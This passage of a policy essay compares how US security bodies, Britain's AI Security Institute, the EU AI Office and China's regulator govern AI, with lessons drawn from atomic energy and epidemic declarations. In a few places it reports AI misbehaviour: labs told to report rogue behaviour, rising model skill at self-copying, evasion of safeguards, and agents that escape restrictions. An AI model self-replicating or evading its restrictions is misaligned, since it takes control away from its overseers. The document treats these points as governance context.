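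The new name does not change what the law covers. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, until Congress acts, the term means the same as "artificial intelligence" in an existing statute, a definition broad enough to include quite ordinary software. Sanders's bill uses "superintelligence" for the systems he wants to ban, so the two sides now use almost the same word for very different things. According to Hindustan Times, the change was meant to improve the public's view of AI. In securitization theory's terms, Trump was trying to make the technology sound less threatening. But in October he wrote that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" "THE ENEMY!" In late November he claimed that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would soon make the new term mandatory, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*,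 which also recalls the October post.

Trump's Super Intelligence Force includes both security and civilian officials. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

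Clayton's career makes him hard to classify. Before he took over national intelligence in 2026, he was a federal prosecutor and chairman of the SEC, which regulates financial markets. He told the Wall Street Journal that AI could follow the example of finance, where the SEC and the Federal Reserve developed risk models with the industry. That is a financial regulator's approach, which his current title would not suggest. His office has no general power over American companies, but the FTC can demand documents and sue companies for deceptive or unfair practices. Ferguson therefore brings legal powers to the Force, although an intelligence official leads it.

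The charter gives the Force 120 days to write a report, making it due in February 2027. The report must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. Press accounts of the Force's work mention finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services, biosecurity and the water supply. The Force will also consider whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Force is to look for ways to strengthen the government's response under existing authorities, which suggests that the charter does not assume new legislation.

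The Force raised the matter with companies before completing its own report. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported on 16 October that it had told AI labs to report incidents, including rogue behavior by their systems, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." Without a statute behind it, this is a request rather than a legal requirement. Still, it is evidence against the expectation that a security body would look only for adversaries, because a system can go rogue without a foreign enemy's involvement.

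Two Democratic members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer, criticized the Force for its lack of legal powers. Trahan said it had no durable strategy backed by congressional authorization, and Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or only publicity. Their criticism is fair so far, but the Force can't answer it until its first report is due in February.

### Security leadership without restraint

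Jay Clayton, the national intelligence chief who now also oversees AI, treats national security as a reason to build AI faster. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* describes a September CNBC interview in which he called the technology a "national security issue" and rejected a pause because other countries are still developing it. "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy," he said of a pause.

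The government has left restraint mainly to the companies. On 29 September executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a one-page White House accord. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that they promised "four layers of controls and audits," including internal evaluations, an outside audit and a review by each company's board. Trump called the standards "morally binding" and said the companies understood that "they have to self-police." He presented the Super Intelligence Force as a sequel to the accord, but El Cronista found nothing that gives the Force a role in enforcing the promises. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and now an outside participant in the Force, told executives who wanted to go slower to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission."

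Khlaaf and Myers West argue that talk of an arms race with China leads people to adopt AI in defense and critical infrastructure before it meets the safety standards that engineers apply to other dangerous systems. They think this may weaken national security, because adversaries can exploit unreliable software. Clayton's position fits their claim about arms-race talk, but their account of motives fits 2026 less well. They describe warnings about existential risk as part of the push for faster adoption, whereas Sanders uses such warnings to demand a ban, and Amodei has asked for a slower pace.

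### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force has the most power to punish of any part of the American arrangement. Attorney General Todd Blanche created it in a memorandum of 13 October, and the department announced it on 5 November. According to the National Law Review, its purpose is to protect American leadership in AI against misuse by foreign states, international criminal organizations, and people or companies engaged in fraud. It coordinates criminal and civil cases, recommends which to prioritize, prepares guidance on judging companies' compliance, and acts as the department's contact with Clayton's Force.

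The task force includes the FBI and the National Security Division, but also the antitrust and civil divisions. If the task force asks, prosecutors are supposed to notify it before they open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. The National Law Review predicts that this will slow investigations and give company lawyers another place to argue against them. ExecutiveGov notes that the memorandum includes language meant to prevent delay and lets prosecutors skip the notification in an emergency.

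None of this creates a new crime or power, nor does it point only toward tougher enforcement. The task force took over the work of an earlier AI group that Trump's executive order of December 2025 had set up to challenge state AI laws in court. It will also advise on legislation, aiming to promote innovation "without burdensome regulation." The same officials may therefore both prosecute people who attack others with AI and help remove rules that bind AI developers. But one of the task force's leaders, Stephen Weiss, said the department would press companies to maintain safeguards over how their systems behave. If prosecutors follow through, they may restrain developers through individual cases.

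### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain changed the name and stated purpose of its AI testing body but kept it in the civilian Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the minister in charge, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

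The government announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, and work more closely with the defense ministry's laboratory. It stayed in the same ministry, and its main job was still to test advanced models. It still had no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

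The institute's work changed less than its new name suggests. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covered loss of control as well as hacking and biology. The best models' success rate on tests of the skills they would need to copy themselves rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025. The researchers also found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested. They continued to study how AI can influence people's political opinions and how people become emotionally dependent on it, subjects that a narrow idea of security would exclude.

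This case is useful evidence because the institute's remit changed while much else stayed the same. The institute added work on crime and dropped work on bias, but its core work changed less, and it kept publishing. The American testers at CAISI stopped publishing on instructions from administration officials, so orders from above may matter more here than whether a body's name includes the word "security".

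The British case is a limited test. The ministry stayed in charge throughout, so the renaming cannot show what would have happened if an intelligence agency had taken over. The institute might also have expanded its work on crime without the new name, since criminals were using AI more.

### The European AI Office

The European AI Office most closely resembles the civilian regulator in Sanders's proposal. It is part of the European Commission and oversees the rules for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Those rules began to apply to new models on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order the model's developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever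 is higher.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model's capabilities could create a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The US Treasury uses the same threshold to restrict American investment in AI in China, a rival, whereas the EU uses it to identify models that its regulator should examine, whatever country the company comes from.

A code of practice that independent experts drafted for the AI Office names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A civilian regulator can therefore cover everything in the NSA's benchmark and much more. But the AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so the office has no authority over some of the most dangerous uses.

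The office publishes its rules, but companies send it their detailed risk reports in confidence, and under the code they publish summaries only where this is necessary to deal with the risk. The code does require companies to report promptly to the office. For example, a company must send a first report within two days if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Clayton's Force is still considering whether American companies should have any such legal duty.

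The office spent most of its first two years on guidelines and persuading companies to sign the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The code was voluntary but had some force, because every company knew binding powers were coming. When Sanders spoke in December, the office had held those powers for only four months. A case that moves from a document request to testing can easily take longer than that, so it is too early to judge the office by its fines or recalls. Companies that released models before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

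### China's use of the security claim

*Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) argues that China's central government was securitizing AI to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. In the Copenhagen School's examples, leaders usually call something a security matter to get permission to break the rules. Beijing has less need of permission, but it needed effort from groups with other priorities, such as a city government that could spend its money on roads or a company that could buy foreign technology.

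Zeng thinks the claim found a receptive audience because of China's historical anxieties about its technology, the regime's concern for its own security, and tension with other great powers. But he warned that securitization could push China toward an inward-looking techno-nationalism that would damage its AI industry. The shrinking performance gap that Abiri cites suggests the damage has been small so far. It doesn't show that securitization caused the progress, and China's companies might have done even better with more foreign cooperation.

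In 2023, after Zeng wrote, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies, including the police ministry, issued rules for generative AI. Companies whose services can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated content. The government had invoked security to get companies to build AI, and it now also invokes security to control what their systems produce.

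The Cyberspace Administration of China is hard to classify as either a security agency or a civilian regulator. It publishes rules, reviews companies and imposes penalties, as a civilian regulator does. But it is also the office of a Communist Party commission and censors political content, so it uses regulation to protect the regime's security. The distinction between security and civilian bodies is less informative in a country where the ruling party controls the army, the police and the regulator.

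### The same words in different institutions

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) ask why the United States, the European Union and China talk about AI safety in similar terms but govern AI so differently. They collected official policy texts from 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, Biden's broad AI order of October 2023 and China's *Global AI Governance Initiative*. They then mapped which terms tend to appear together within a sliding fifteen-word window.

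To measure how closely two terms belong together, they used *normalized pointwise mutual information*:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. The score is 0 if the terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they appear only together. Guo and Zhang also counted how many other terms each term connects to, and identified the terms that connect to well-connected ones. They treat these terms as a sign of how a government carries out its policy.

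| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Term with the most connections** | "high risk" (0.367) | "risk" (0.388) | *anquan*, which means both safety and security (0.286) |
| **Terms with the best-connected neighbors** | conformity assessment, notified body | education, employment, finance | generated content, labeling |
| **Closest to "safety" or *anquan*** | health (0.517) | robustness (0.383) | stability (0.242) |

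From these patterns, they conclude that the European Union treats AI as a product to certify, the United States treats it as a system to make reliable in each sector, and China treats it as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They call this *structural incommensurability*, meaning that the governments share a vocabulary but lack a common object to coordinate on.

The study's evidence from the European texts is solid: "health" appears in 975 windows, and 715 of those also contain "safety." Its finding about American ideas of safety may be right, but it rests on very few words. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows in the American texts, and a single occurrence could account for all of them, because each occurrence of a word falls into about fifteen overlapping windows. "Finance" appears six times, and a few sentences that list sectors of the economy could make such words look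 central.

The American findings are also out of date because the texts predate the order of June 2026, which barely uses the word "risk" and puts an intelligence agency at the center. Guo and Zhang warn that their texts cover only 2023 to 2025 and that official language may not match what officials do. But they go too far in arguing that the governments are not competing over the same thing. OpenAI can sell one model in both Europe and America. The AI Office may ask whether the model could escape control and the NSA whether it can hack a bank, but they would be examining the same model, and each could learn from the other's tests.

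### What the cases can establish

| Body | Main threats | What it publishes | What it can compel | What it has done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NSA, under the June order** | Cyberattacks, foreign theft | Very little; the benchmark is classified | Nothing under the order | Received the main role in identifying frontier models |
| **Super Intelligence Force** | Falling behind; attacks on infrastructure; AI incidents | Report to the president due in February 2027 | Nothing itself, though the FTC has its own powers | Told companies to report incidents |
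| **Justice Department task force** | Foreign and criminal misuse, fraud | Its aims and leadership | Investigations and charges under existing law | Took over the department's earlier AI group |
| **UK AI Security Institute** | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime, loss of control | Many test results and research papers | Nothing | Tested models and funded research |
| **EU AI Office** | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Rules and guidance; most company reports stay confidential | Documents, testing, changes, recalls, fines | Oversaw the code of practice; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
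| **Cyberspace Administration of China** | Political instability, harmful content | Rules and lists of registered services | Assessments, registration, labeling, penalties | Registered services and required labels |

A few cases can disprove a sweeping claim. The Super Intelligence Force shows that a security official can take charge of AI and still oppose slowing it down, and Britain's institute shows that a body with a security remit can publish a great deal.

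These cases can't establish how much it matters whether a body is a security agency or a civilian regulator, because the bodies also differ in country, legal system, age and political leadership. Three of the six belong to the same American administration. If Trump prefers voluntary agreements, all three will reflect that preference, and counting them separately would overstate the evidence.

The powers in the table depend more on the law than on whether a body is a security agency or a civilian one. The European and Chinese regulators can give orders to AI companies because binding rules let them. The British institute is as civilian as the European office, but it has to ask for cooperation, as the NSA does under the June order. The Pentagon can also pressure a company, as its dispute with Anthropic showed, but mainly because it is a large customer. If a president moved AI testing from the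 NSA to a civilian agency, that would change who sees the results, but the new agency still could not recall a model unless Congress gave it that power.

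## What atomic energy and epidemics show about who is in charge

In 1945 Congress faced an explicit choice between military and civilian control of atomic energy, and it argued about this for ten months. Whenever an epidemic begins, governments have to decide how much of the response to give to soldiers and how much to health officials. Both fields have a much longer record than AI governance.

### The May-Johnson and McMahon bills

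When the Second World War ended, the US Army ran the whole American atomic program, from the uranium plants at Oak Ridge to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. According to the Nuclear Museum, the War Department drafted a bill to govern atomic energy in peacetime, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October 1945. *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) explains that the bill would have put all forms of atomic energy under a commission of military and civilian experts and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison.

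President Truman wanted Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill quickly. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime project, told a House hearing that only government control could prevent misuse. Some of the most senior physicists, including Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, found the bill acceptable. But many scientists in Chicago and at Oak Ridge thought it was designed to keep nuclear research under military control, which they had tolerated during the war but did not want in peacetime.

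These scientists became political activists, as the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes, and the press listened because they had built the bomb. Their standing resembled that of Hinton and Bengio today, though they used it partly to ask for less secrecy. Truman withdrew his support for the bill, and on 20 December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute that gave control to a civilian commission. Groves opposed the substitute as too weak on security, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's history of the dispute. He also objected to civilians holding the weapons, but both houses passed McMahon's bill, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946 as the Atomic Energy Act.

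### What the civilian commission did

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946) made the Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country and of nearly every plant that could produce it. The president appointed the commission's five members with the Senate's consent. A company needed a license to use atomic energy, and the commission could issue one only after reporting on that use and giving Congress ninety days to consider the report.

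The armed forces kept several ways to influence the commission. The head of the commission's Division of Military Application had to be a member of the armed forces. A Military Liaison Committee, with representatives from the War and Navy Departments, had the right to full information on anything it considered relevant to military uses. The committee had no veto, but it could appeal the commission's actions to the secretary of war or the secretary of the navy, either of whom could take the dispute to the president.

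The Act also created a category called *restricted data*. This covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the commission decided was safe to publish. Unlike most secret information, which an official has to classify, restricted data was secret from the moment it existed, even if a scientist with no government job had worked it out alone. Anyone who disclosed restricted data in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty if a jury recommended it. The Act put civilians in charge, but its secrecy penalties were harsher than those in the bill the Army had preferred. One likely reason is that news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while the Senate was working on McMahon's bill.

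In its first decade the commission spent much of its effort on weapons. The American stockpile grew from about a dozen bombs in 1947 to roughly 300 in 1950 and more than 18,000 in 1960. The country's first full-scale civilian nuclear power plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, did not start up until December 1957. In 1949 the commission's scientific advisers recommended against a rapid program to build a hydrogen bomb, and three of the five civilian commissioners agreed. Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead anyway, and the commission's laboratories built the weapon.

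The statute made everything the commission did subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". The president decided each year how much fissionable material to produce, had to approve the manufacture of bombs, and could order the commission to deliver them to the armed forces. Commissioners who objected to making weapons would have had to comply or resign.

The threat explains much of the rest. Truman, urging Congress to act, wrote to McMahon that the commission should be ready to carry out international agreements on inspection and on the production of fissionable material (Truman, in *Letter to Senator McMahon*). If the Baruch Plan, whose failure Sears studied, had succeeded, it would have produced such an agreement, and the same five civilians might have spent the 1950s helping inspectors. Instead, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and the Korean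 War began the next year.

Civilian control still made some difference. In 1948 the Pentagon asked for custody of the bombs and Truman refused, so the commission kept them until presidents gradually handed most of them over during the 1950s. The commission also supplied radioactive materials to hospitals and researchers, which a military body might have done less readily. But the program still served military purposes under a civilian head, because Congress had written those purposes into the commission's job. Anyone designing an AI regulator should therefore pay at least as much attention to its stated objectives, and to who can overrule it, as to whether its director is a civilian.

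### How health officials declare an emergency

The US secretary of health and human services, a civilian, can declare a public health emergency without waiting for the president. MACPAC's *Federal emergency authorities* explains that this power comes from section 319 of the Public Health Service Act. After declaring an emergency, the secretary can make grants, sign contracts, investigate the disease and relax some rules on health care. The declaration lapses after ninety days unless the secretary renews it.

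Health Secretary Alex Azar declared an emergency over COVID-19 on 31 January 2020, and President Trump declared one on 13 March (Lister and Halchin, *Federal Emergency and Major Disaster Declarations for the COVID-19 Pandemic*). *Emergency Authorities Under the National Emergencies Act, Stafford Act, and Public Health* (Elsea, Sykes and colleagues, 2020) counts 117 sections of the U.S. Code that a president's national emergency could activate, far more than the secretary's declaration could.

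Yet Trump's first use of his powers was mostly administrative. He activated a provision that let Azar waive requirements in Medicare, Medicaid and other health programs, but only for as long as Azar's own emergency declaration lasted. Two weeks later, Trump authorized a call-up of military reservists under the same national emergency by specifying a different statute.

The director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO), a United Nations agency, can determine that an event is a *public health emergency of international concern* if it is extraordinary, threatens other countries through the spread of disease, and may require a coordinated international response. He normally consults a committee of outside experts first, but the decision is his.

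WHO's response to Ebola in 2026 suggests that a civilian body that explains its decisions can also act fast. On 17 May, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the current director-general, declared an emergency over the disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda before convening the committee. According to WHO (2026), no director-general had done this before. The committee met two days later and agreed with him. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives eight laboratory-confirmed cases and 246 suspected ones in one Congolese province, along with two confirmed cases in Uganda's capital. It goes through each of the three criteria and acknowledges that nobody knew how many people had the disease. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November.

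However, an international declaration has little legal force. ASIL Insights (2024) explains that it allows the director-general to issue temporary recommendations, but governments don't have to follow them. WHO's *Proposed amendments in accordance with decision WHA75(9)* (2023) discusses proposals to delete the word "non-binding" from the definition of these recommendations, but governments kept the word when they revised the rules in 2024. WHO's advice in May included screening travelers who leave the affected countries and told all other countries not to close their borders, because people would then cross at unmonitored places. During COVID-19, many governments restricted travel against similar advice. In Floyd's terms, the declaration is mostly a securitizing request, although it comes with evidence and an official procedure that Sanders's speech lacked.

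| | US health secretary | WHO director-general | US president |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test for declaring** | A disease or other cause creates a public health emergency | Extraordinary event, risk of international spread, possible need for coordination | None in the National Emergencies Act |
| **Usual source of advice** | Public health officials | A committee of outside experts | Anyone the president chooses |
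| **What it unlocks** | Grants, contracts, investigations, relaxed health rules | Non-binding recommendations | Whichever emergency statutes the president specifies, including a reserve call-up |
| **Time limit without renewal** | 90 days | Three months for each set of recommendations | One year |

The differences in power come from statutes and treaties, so Azar could not have called up reservists however serious he thought the threat was. The declaring body probably has more effect on what the public learns. WHO published its reasoning on the day of its declaration, whereas the NSA's benchmark for AI models is classified. But WHO's openness is partly due to the kind of threat it faced, because a virus can't adapt in response to a published report.

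### Elbe on securitizing HIV/AIDS

None of these health declarations requires anyone to call a disease a threat to national security, but some campaigners have done so because security issues attract money. In January 2000 the United Nations Security Council met to discuss AIDS, its first meeting on a health issue. That July, in Resolution 1308, it warned that the epidemic might threaten stability and security and asked for better HIV prevention among peacekeepers.

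Stefan Elbe (2006) argues in *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* that calling AIDS a security threat creates an ethical dilemma. It could raise awareness and bring in resources for people who badly need treatment. But it could also shift the response from civil society to military and intelligence organizations, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people living with HIV.

Elbe also worries about what he calls a "threat-defense" logic. If governments fight AIDS because it endangers them, their help depends on national interest and may stop when that interest changes. They can justify treating soldiers and elites first, since these groups keep the state secure. People with HIV may also come to seem dangerous, at a time when campaigners are trying to persuade the public to see them as ordinary people with an illness. Elbe doesn't think we can use securitization theory to decide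 whether the benefits outweigh the harms, but he hopes that people who know about the harms can reduce them.

*The HIV-AIDS national security nexus*, a doctoral thesis by Harley Feldbaum, provides some evidence for the gains. It finds clear benefits where policymakers presented the disease as a direct security threat and gave it priority, with Uganda and Thailand as early examples. The thesis also examines how securitization affected funding, including funding for the American AIDS program that President George W. Bush announced in 2003. Congress authorized $15 billion for that program over five years, although many of its supporters had humanitarian or religious reasons and might have backed it without the security argument.

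The harm was probably smaller than Elbe feared, at least in the American program. Its coordinator worked in the State Department, and most of its money paid for civilian treatment, prevention and care. Resolution 1308 fits his argument better, because it concentrated on soldiers. Other scholars doubt that AIDS became a security issue at all. Rushton finds that the United Nations never discussed AIDS mainly as a security issue, and McInnes (2006) finds in *HIV/aids and security* that the links between the disease and insecurity are weaker than the Security Council claimed.

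The nature of the threat seems to explain the civilian response best. HIV spreads slowly, and controlling it takes decades of testing, drugs and advice, which armies are not especially good at providing. In *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics*, Selgelid and Enemark consider reserving securitization for rapidly spreading diseases, because securitization may lead governments to suspend ordinary rights. This rule would exclude HIV, despite the number of people it has killed.

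### Soldiers against Ebola and COVID-19

In a fast epidemic, a health ministry can run out of trucks, laboratories and staff within weeks. The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 infected more than 28,600 people and killed over 11,000, according to Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency*. In September 2014 Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity that usually avoids working with armies, asked governments to send military and civilian teams trained to handle biological hazards.

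The United States had about 2,800 troops in the region at the peak, mostly in Liberia, and Britain sent about 750 to Sierra Leone. They built treatment centers, moved supplies, ran laboratories and trained health workers, but they generally did not treat Ebola patients. Civilian aid agencies led both countries' efforts. Most of the American centers opened when cases in Liberia were already falling, and several never admitted an Ebola patient. The centers might have been essential if the epidemic had continued to grow, as many experts expected when the troops set out.

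In August 2014, Liberia's own soldiers and police sealed off West Point, a crowded district of the capital, to stop Ebola from spreading. When residents tried to get out, soldiers opened fire, and a teenage boy died. The government lifted the quarantine after about ten days. In the same country and the same epidemic, some soldiers built clinics under civilian direction while others shot at the people they were supposed to protect. Militarization depends on who gives the orders and what the troops are for, so counting troops is a poor way to measure it.

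COVID-19 comes close to providing the test that was missing for AI, because different kinds of institution handled the same danger. Britain put 20,000 military personnel on standby in March 2020. They helped build temporary hospitals and run testing sites at the request of civilian authorities, but did not police the lockdown. The Philippines put its defense secretary and several retired generals in charge of carrying out its pandemic response, and soldiers helped enforce the restrictions. In April 2020, President Rodrigo Duterte told the police and the army to shoot dead anyone who caused trouble and endangered their lives.

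This difference cannot be due to the virus, but it may not be due to putting generals in charge either. Duterte had overseen a violent campaign against drugs for years before the pandemic, and he would probably have threatened people whoever ran the task force. This is the selection problem again, since a leader who favors force is also likely to appoint soldiers.

In the United States, the choice of statute affected who paid and who commanded. Elsea and her colleagues report that Trump used the Stafford Act, a disaster law, to direct the Pentagon to coordinate some of the National Guard's pandemic work and the Department of Homeland Security to fund it. Governors kept command of these troops. More than 40,000 Guard members were on duty by May 2020, many testing people or packing food. The name of a declaration can be a bad guide to how military its measures will be, since a civilian disaster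 law was used to fund soldiers and a national emergency let officials relax Medicare rules.

Military help was also sometimes poorly suited to the need. The Navy's hospital ship *Comfort* arrived in New York in March 2020 with about 1,000 beds and treated only 182 patients. It was sent to treat people without COVID-19, but there were fewer of them than planners had expected because the city had shut down. As in Liberia, the armed forces quickly supplied what they already knew how to provide, much as Allison's account of organizations would predict.

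### Where the comparison with AI fails

The biggest difference between atomic energy and AI is who owns the technology. The government already owned the atomic program, so Congress could order the Army to transfer it, including the bombs and factories, to a civilian commission. Congress could create a civilian commission for AI, but it would start without a model or a laboratory and would depend on private companies for much of its information. In 1946 the two serious candidates for control were both parts of the government, but for AI there is a third candidate, the companies, which already have control.

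In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Scholars often mention private ownership as a difference between AI and nuclear technology. They also note that AI is software with uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a specific military technology. Chips would also be harder for inspectors to detect than uranium, because chips are not radioactive.

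A restricted-data rule for AI would be much harder to enforce than the original. It would have to cover researchers at competing companies and universities, many of whom publish their work or move between countries. Even the Manhattan Project could not keep its secrets. Hatz describes the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that Soviet spying at Los Alamos is a warning to anyone who hopes to gain time for safety research through secrecy. Hatz argues that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is still useful, and that the radical proposals of the 1940s make it easier to discuss ambitious ones now, including a government-led Manhattan Project for AI.

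Epidemics also differ from AI in that nobody wants one. A government has no reason to fear that a rival will get Ebola first, and no company makes money by selling the virus. Health officials sometimes meet fierce opposition to their measures, but they don't have to weigh any benefits of the disease, whereas the benefits of AI are the main reason not to stop developing it.

Epidemics also have an agreed measure of danger. A laboratory can establish whether a patient has Ebola, and in May 2026 eight of the first thirteen samples tested positive. Officials can then count cases and deaths and see whether they are rising. Declaring an emergency still takes judgment, so the governments that amended the health regulations in 2024 asked WHO to develop a risk assessment approach for these declarations and to review it regularly with them (World Health Assembly's *Amendments to the International Health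 Regulations (2005)*).

People who want to declare an AI emergency have no comparable count to rely on. They could count cyberattacks, agents that evade their restrictions, or models that pass a dangerous test, but each would give a different picture. The threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations is precise, but it measures the computation used to train a model, not what the model can do. Hatz notes that there is also no international consensus on the risks of AI like the one that followed Hiroshima.

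Who declares the emergency probably matters more for AI than it has for epidemics, because there is no agreed measure of when AI becomes an emergency. A military laboratory and a civilian one would get the same result from an Ebola sample. But an intelligence agency and a civilian regulator examining the same AI model might use different tests and thresholds and reach opposite conclusions about whether there is an emergency, without either being able to prove the other wrong.

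## How a declaration could militarize AI governance

Securitizing AI, or calling it a threat to survival, does not necessarily militarize it. Militarization is the transfer of control, money, secrecy rules or purposes to military and intelligence bodies. Sanders, for example, treats AI as a threat but wants a civilian agency to deal with it. Militarization can also happen without securitization, as when the Pentagon buys large amounts of AI without any claim that the nation's survival depends on it.

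A declaration of emergency could turn the securitization of AI into militarization, but only through particular legal powers, most of which presidents already have without a declaration.

### The steps and the powers behind them

The easiest step is to keep tests and incidents secret. Presidents can classify information under their own executive orders without an emergency, which is how the NSA's AI benchmark became secret. However, the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so it usually cannot classify a company's own record of an accident. The Invention Secrecy Act covers private work, but only if the inventor applies for a patent. A declaration could make a small difference to how long secrecy orders under that Act last. An order normally lasts a year at a time, but if the president invokes the Act's emergency provision, it lasts until six months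 after the emergency ends.

Officials can also keep discussions private without classifying them. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel on military technology whose leaders include Elon Musk. Three watchdog groups sued under the law that requires federal advisory committees to be open to the public. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* reports that on 23 November a judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve the panel's records, though she has not yet ruled whether the panel must make them public. Congress can also demand information, but this may become harder because President Trump has told federal contractors to work with the White House when Congress asks about their work, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*.

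The next step is to put military customers first. Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* explains that the 1950 act lets a president require businesses to accept and prioritize government contracts for national defense. A priority order could put a Pentagon training run ahead of a hospital's when both want the same chips. The president can issue such an order without declaring an emergency, but he has to find that it promotes national defense, a term Congress has widened to cover natural hazards, terrorist attacks and other emergencies, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

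The Act's use in October 2026 shows how wide the term has become. With gasoline above four dollars a gallon, Trump invoked the Act to spend $150 million on fuel production. His determination waived some of the statute's usual requirements and authorized Hegseth to fund the projects, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, calls the law a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention. But paying for a refinery with defense money doesn't make it a military installation. Similarly, using the Act on AI would militarize it only if the armed forces also decided what the computers were for. Congress can stop any of this by amending the Act or by not renewing it, which would let most of it lapse.

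Forcing a company to change its product is harder than forcing it to sell an existing one. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argues that the legality of compulsion depends on what the government demands, and that the Act's ambiguities help both sides. An order to sell the Pentagon a model already on the market resembles an ordinary priority contract. An order to retrain the model without its safeguards would be more like making the company design a new product. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the Act's power to allocate goods has been largely untested since the Korean War, so a court's ruling would be hard to predict.

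A declaration would matter more if a president wanted to disconnect AI systems. Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president shut down radio equipment in a proclaimed national emergency, and wired networks if he proclaims a war or the threat of one. Congress wrote these provisions in the 1930s and 1940s for broadcasters and telephone lines. A company whose data center was disconnected would sue, but the data center would be offline during the lawsuit.

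The military usually directs research by funding it, which doesn't require an emergency either. But an emergency would help a president if Congress had refused to authorize a project. Section 2808 of Title 10 lets the defense secretary carry out military construction that Congress has not authorized, if a declared emergency requires the use of the armed forces. Trump used it for part of the border wall, and a president could try to build a military data center the same way. He would have to explain why an AI emergency required troops and how the data center would support them, and he could spend only money that Congress had already provided for military construction. He would also need researchers willing to work there, who have plenty of other offers.

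Rivals' responses don't depend on American law. If the Pentagon took over American AI research, China's leaders might put more Chinese research under the army, and American officials could then cite this as proof they were right. Reliable information about what each side is building could slow this escalation, which is one reason the proposed incident warning system with China matters.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

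In 2026 the Pentagon tried to dictate the terms on which Anthropic, an AI company, would supply it, and threatened to use the Defense Production Act. No president had declared an emergency for this. Anthropic sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the events in detail.

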